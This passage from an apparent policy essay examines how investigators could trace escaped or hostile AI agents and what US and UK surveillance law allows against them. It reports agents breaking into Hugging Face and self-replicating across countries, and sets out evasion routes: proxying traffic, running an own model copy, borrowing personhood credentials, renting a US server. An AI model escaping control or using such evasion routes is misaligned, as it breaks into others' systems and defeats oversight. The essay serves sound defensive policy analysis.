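A second attempt with a new combination would help. If the two results were independent and only accounts that matched both times counted, the expected number of innocent matches would fall to 0.4 (100,000 × 0.002²), but the chance of finding the right account would also fall to 62% (0.79²). However, a customer with thousands of similar conversations would be more likely to match twice by chance. Chocron and colleagues intend the results as a ranked list for people to review, which seems right for evidence of this quality.

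The conversations in these tests were artificial, and the error rate for hacking comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

The method also depends on the vendor keeping records of what each account sent to the model and when. Not all vendors do, and some delete the records after a time. The investigator also has to reach the agent while it is still reading new material. That would have been impossible in the Medicare case, because the Australian government learned of the break-in 84 days later. If the agent is using a stolen key, the search will find the victim's account, as it would have found METR's, but the vendor could still cancel the key and stop the agent.

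### What honest users would give up

Tracing requires no labels from ordinary users, but the vendor must store what they write. The other schemes reduce anonymity more directly. Chan and colleagues warn that websites could use a long-lasting agent ID to track its user across the internet, as they do with cookies, and that governments could force AI companies to reveal who was behind an ID. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or role rather than an individual. They also say their protocol isn't suitable for agents that avoid identifying themselves.

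Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, describe a system that would let a site distinguish wanted from unwanted bots, and limit their traffic, without connecting a request to a particular sender. Adler and colleagues argue that personhood credentials could prevent a greater loss of privacy. They fear that if deceptive AI overwhelms websites, institutions will demand legal identification and link it to everything a person does online.

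These protections also help an adversary. Suppose an AI persuades someone to lend it a personhood credential and uses it on twenty websites. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so investigators can't use the credential to link the accounts, and the issuer can't tell them who lent it. Such a credential limits how many accounts an AI can have, but its designers deliberately prevented it from serving as an identity anchor across services.

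### Which adversaries the schemes would reach

| Adversary | Signed identifiers | Personhood credentials | Tracing through a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty agent with an honest operator | Lead to the operator's address if the agent signs | Little effect | Likely to find the account, often with a simple code |
| A criminal's agent on a hosted model | Stop it from using another agent's name | Limit how many accounts it can open | May find the account if the vendor keeps records |
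| An agent using somebody else's model account | Stop it from using another agent's name unless it has also stolen the signing key | Limit how many accounts it can open | May find the victim's account, which the vendor can block |
| An AI running its own copy of a model | Stop it from using another agent's name | Limit how many accounts it can open | No effect |

Signed identifiers are most useful when an agent misbehaves and its operator wants to know. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had such an operator, OpenAI, but signatures would probably not have identified them. OpenAI hadn't meant them to reach the internet, and they sent their traffic through other people's machines, where nothing would have added OpenAI's signature. Tracing would have been more likely to identify them, because whatever the agents read had to return to models at OpenAI, whichever route it took. OpenAI would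 have needed to search the records of its internal tests as well as those of its customers.

An AI that ran its own model would avoid that search. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, so that sites requiring IDs don't exclude them. A hostile AI could presumably apply for one too. Sites could still refuse it a payment or a new account until it proved that a person was behind it, so it would have to find somebody willing to lend it a credential.

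## Does surveillance law reach an adversary that is not a person?

An investigator who traces an AI agent to an account or a server still needs legal authority to read the agent's messages or remove it. An American agency usually has to show that a target is a certain kind of person before it can monitor the target's communications. To search, seize or alter property, it mainly has to show what the property contains or how somebody has used it. The rules for property fit an AI that nobody directs much better than the rules for monitoring do.

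### Who counts as a person

For foreign intelligence surveillance, the U.S. Code defines a person as any individual or "any group, entity, association, corporation, or foreign power". This covers Anton Velk as an individual and his trading company as a corporation, and he remains the target if he directs AI agents. If nobody directs the AI, the only word that might cover it is "entity", which the Code doesn't define here. Courts often interpret a vague word in a list by the words around it, which in this case describe organisations of people. A judge might therefore decide that "entity" excludes the AI, or that Congress chose a broad word on purpose.

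No court or agency is known to have applied this definition to an AI, so the analysis of nationality and location that follows is based on the definition's wording, not on settled law.

Section 702, in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, allows the government to target only "persons reasonably believed to be located outside the United States", and bars it from targeting US persons anywhere. A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident, an association with a substantial number of such members, or a company incorporated in the United States. An AI is none of these, so if it counts as a person, it is a non-US person, even if an American company trained it in California. But if the law treats that company as the target, the target is a US person and Section 702 does not allow the government to target it.

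| Who or what is the target | Is it a "person"? | Is it a US person? | Can Section 702 apply if the target is abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velk, who directs the agents | Yes | No | Yes |
| An American company whose agents have escaped | Yes | Yes | No |
| An American whose stolen account the agents use | Yes | Yes | No |
| The AI itself | Only if it is an "entity" | No | Perhaps |

The purpose of the collection may be a bigger obstacle than the word "person". The government must be seeking foreign intelligence in one of the four approved categories, and an AI that steals computing power for its own use doesn't clearly fit any of them.

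The NSA has had this problem with human hackers. ProPublica's *New Snowden Documents Reveal Secret Memos Expanding Spying* describes two Justice Department memos from 2012. They let the agency search internet traffic for particular internet addresses and "cybersignatures", patterns associated with break-ins, but only if it could tie each one to a foreign government. The agency complained of a "huge collection gap" because it often couldn't tell who was behind an attack, and it drafted a new category for any malicious hacking. A former senior official told ProPublica that the government never asked the court to approve it.

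These memos are the closest known precedent for using Section 702 to target something other than a person, but they still required a government to be behind the target. They are also old, and the later ban on collecting messages that only mention a target may limit searches for code inside other people's traffic.

### Where an AI is, and whose messages it sends

Suppose an undirected AI runs on rented machines in Finland, India and Virginia. If all the copies count as one target, part of that target is inside the United States. The NSA has to drop a target who enters the country, so on this reading an AI could block collection everywhere by renting one server in Virginia.

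If each copy is a separate target, the NSA could monitor the copies in Finland and India but not the one in Virginia. This reading seems more practical, but any evidence an analyst finds that the copies belong together strengthens the argument that they are one target, which weakens the legal basis for monitoring any of them.

An analyst may not know where a copy of an AI is. The NSA presumes that a person whose location is unknown is not a US person unless there is evidence to the contrary (*Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency*, 2024). Restore the Fourth objects in *Is FISA 702 A Domestic Surveillance Program* (2026) that the Section 702 programme can therefore take in Americans who hide their location with a VPN or the Tor network. An AI that used the same tools would benefit less from the rules that protect Americans, but the Americans around it would also lose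 protection.

Collection would also bring in the messages of everyone who corresponded with the AI, such as a contractor who rented its servers or a company it was trying to deceive. The NSA regards every user of a selector as a target, so if an AI took over an American's email account, monitoring that account would also target the American. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used several accounts belonging to other people. If the owner of one was American, the NSA could not have tasked it under Section 702, and investigators would have needed the owner's consent or another kind of court order.

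### What the lapse of Section 702 changes

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. Orders already in force continue until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In March, the surveillance court approved a year of collection, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, gives 17 March 2027 as the end date. As of 18 November, congressional negotiators had not decided whether to renew the section through the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the section's supporters want to do so before Democrats, who would probably reform it, take the majority.

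Without a renewal, the government will generally need an individual order from the surveillance court for each target it monitors from inside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, the application can describe a target whose identity is unknown, so an AI's lack of a name would not rule out an order. But the court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that it uses the account or place the government wants to monitor. Foreign powers include governments, terrorist groups, and a foreign "entity" that spreads weapons of mass destruction, even without a state behind it. An AI hacking on its own behalf would usually fall outside all of these categories.

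Congress has expanded the definition of "agent of a foreign power" before. In 2004 it added a "lone wolf" rule, which let the court treat a foreigner engaged in international terrorism as such an agent without proof that he worked for anyone. The rule expired in 2020, and the government said it had never used it.

These limits apply mostly to collection inside the United States or with the help of American companies. When the NSA monitors foreigners' communications from abroad, it usually relies on Executive Order 12333. This presidential order also concerns foreign governments, organisations and persons, but collection under it needs no court's approval, so no judge has to decide in advance whether, for example, a server in Finland belongs to one of them.

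### Orders against domains and infected computers

Police can sometimes act against the machines instead. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, a spying program that the department attributed to hackers working for the Chinese state, from about 4,258 computers in the United States. French police and a security company had gained control of a server that the infected computers contacted. They found that the server could send a command that made PlugX delete itself. The FBI tested the command to check that it didn't damage anything else, then obtained nine warrants to send it to American machines between August 2024 and January 2025.

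The warrants relied on a 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A judge can normally authorise searches only in their own district. The change allows one warrant to cover computers in many districts when somebody has used technology to hide a computer's location, or when investigators are looking into a crime that has damaged computers in at least five districts. The FBI still had to show probable cause that the computers held evidence of the crime or tools used to commit it. It didn't have to identify the individual hackers, and the owners of the computers were not suspects.

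In an earlier case, in 2011, the US government sued 13 unidentified "John Does" over Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords. It seized five command servers and 29 domain names with warrants. A federal court in Connecticut also let it run a substitute server, which sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the program. The lawsuit relied on statutes that allow a judge to stop ongoing fraud and illegal interception. The government therefore had to show that somebody was probably committing these offences, but it didn't have to identify them.

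The same methods could remove an AI from American computers it had hijacked. They would be harder to use on machines it had rented, because it would not have damaged them. Investigators would need an ordinary warrant for the server or an order to the hosting company. For a computer known to be in Finland or India, they would also need that country's help, since an American warrant doesn't normally authorise a search there. A formal request for foreign evidence can take months, but in the Palisade experiment an agent copied itself across four countries in under three hours.

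Both methods also require a crime, and American computer crime law is written for human offenders. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), no court has ruled on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies to frontier AI. The firm thinks the law can reach the people responsible, partly because of *United States v. Morris*. In 1988, a student released a self-replicating program that spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to gain unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

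*Morris* helps if a person knowingly released the AI, but much less if the AI escaped from a developer that never intended it to enter anyone else's computer. A judge might still issue a warrant early in such a case, when a human attacker would be the most likely explanation. If later evidence pointed to an AI acting alone, the legal basis for another warrant could weaken.

Victims have a more direct option under US wiretap law, which lets the owner of a computer authorise investigators to monitor a trespasser's communications with it, provided they collect only those. Hugging Face could have invited the FBI to monitor its intruder under this provision. The law defines a trespasser as a person, so the provision may not cover an AI intruder, but the owner's consent alone would often be enough to let investigators see what happened on the owner's machines.

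### What British law allows

British law makes it easier to aim an order at equipment. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an equipment interference warrant lets the authorities hack devices to obtain communications or other information. The warrant can name a person or organisation, but it can also cover equipment in a particular place or equipment that may be in use for a particular activity. A warrant could therefore cover servers used in a specific series of break-ins even if nobody had decided whether a person was responsible. Deleting the AI from those servers would probably need separate authority, because the warrant is for obtaining information.

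The intelligence agencies can also apply for bulk warrants, which don't require a named target. For example, a bulk interception warrant may cover the traffic on an undersea cable. A minister must decide that the collection is proportionate and necessary for national security, and a senior judge must approve the decision. Analysts may examine the material only for purposes listed in the warrant. They need further authorisation to search for the content of messages from somebody known to be in Britain.

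The Act counts a signal between two machines as a communication, but a bulk interception warrant must mainly seek communications that *individuals* outside the British Islands send or receive. If a copy of an AI in Finland sends notes to another copy in India, arguably no individual sends or receives them. In practice, an agency could probably still collect the notes under a warrant obtained to monitor people, since that warrant would already cover the whole cable.

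In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* that bulk interception could be lawful in principle, but that Britain's earlier system had lacked adequate safeguards, including independent authorisation of warrants. The British approach avoids much of the argument over who the target is, but it also collects communications from many people who are not targets.

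### The people on the same server

A surveillance order aimed at a thing, such as a server or a model, affects everyone who uses it. A hijacked server belongs to a victim, a rented one may hold other customers' files, and a popular model has millions of users. If an order covered every session that carried a popular model's fingerprint, nearly all of them would be innocent, so the fingerprint alone seems unlikely to give probable cause to search them.

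American courts have faced a similar issue with orders aimed at a place. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's location records of everyone within 150 metres of the scene during an hour around the robbery. The first batch of data covered 19 accounts. The Supreme Court decided the case, *Chatrie v. United States*, in June 2026. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the Court had already required a warrant for longer periods of location history, and it extended that reasoning to even a short period. An order for records of everyone who used a certain model during an attack would have a similar form, though a court might not consider those records as private as location history.

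Watching an attack can also expose its victims, because when the NSA copies the traffic of a hacker who is stealing files, it gets the files too. According to an internal document quoted by ProPublica, searches for hackers' signatures "pull in a lot". An NSA lawyer suggested keeping the stolen data apart from the agency's usual database, so that analysts working on other subjects couldn't search it. emptywheel's *The Timing of the Contemplated Upstream Cyber Grab* (2015) adds that an agency following signatures is more likely to target hackers inside the United States without realising it. An AI with copies in several countries would increase that risk.

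Removal orders intrude in a different way. The PlugX warrants let the FBI send commands to thousands of private computers before their owners knew. Few owners would want to keep a Chinese spying program, but deleting an AI could be more contentious, because the same open-weight model might also be doing legitimate work on the machine, and deleting it could destroy evidence of what the hostile copy had done.

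### Data the government can buy

Agencies can also buy records from commercial data brokers. According to Just Security, they argue that the Supreme Court's warrant requirement covers only data they compel a company to hand over, so they don't seek a warrant for data they buy. A purchase doesn't require a target, so nobody has to decide whether an AI is a person or where it is.

Most of what brokers sell would be little use against an AI. Location records from phones show where people go, and an AI has no phone. Records of internet traffic could be more useful because they may show which servers have communicated. Just Security cites reports that several branches of the US military have bought access to a database that adds more than 100 billion such records a day. A buyer who already knew one of the AI's servers could look for others that had exchanged data with it. But most of the records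 would concern people, and some reportedly include their browsing history or the contents of their messages.

AI also makes this data reveal more about people. Just Security points out that language models can match anonymous accounts to named ones based on what people write and how they write it. An agency that bought data to find an AI could end up with a tool that identifies people much better than it identifies the AI.

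The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't take it up. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an end to such purchases, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026).

### The case for new powers and the case against

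Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies are no longer enough. He wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases, and a government response defined before the next serious incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it would let the authorities shut down a model that had gone rogue. DW explains that the company responsible would have to disable or slow the technical processes the model depends on. That could stop agents on a company's own machines but would do little against an AI that had copied itself elsewhere.

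Those proposals concern companies' duties more than surveillance. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, supports renewing Section 702 itself and says the country needs it. However, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not yet caused a substantial fall in collection, according to the newsletter. Clayton wants a renewal soon because communications companies might otherwise refuse to cooperate.

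Opponents point to how agencies have used their existing powers. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Senate that Congress should not renew Section 702 without sweeping reforms. In her written testimony, Goitein (2026) cites an FBI search method that bypassed required approvals and left no count of the Americans affected. In November, more than two dozen groups, including the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), asked Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages and to stop agencies using purchased data to avoid one. In their letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, the groups argue that AI makes reform more urgent because it lets the government analyse Americans' data more cheaply. Matthew Guariglia of EFF makes a similar point in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026).

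A warrant rule could slow an investigation into an AI that used stolen American accounts, since analysts would need to search for the victims' addresses. But exceptions can make such a rule compatible with these investigations. A warrant amendment that failed on a tied House vote in 2024 had exceptions for emergencies, for people who consented, and for searches using known signatures of malicious code. Most victims would presumably consent.

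The cases of 2026 give little support for a broad new surveillance power. OpenAI's delays came from not searching its own records or not reporting what it found, which mandatory reporting would address directly. The clearest gap in the law concerns an AI that runs on machines it rents and has no operator or state behind it. A narrow law could let a judge authorise the monitoring or seizure of specific servers or accounts on evidence that such an AI was using them to cause serious harm, even if no one had committed a crime. The law would need time limits and rules for deleting other users' data, because investigators would seldom know at first whether they were watching an AI or the account's owner.
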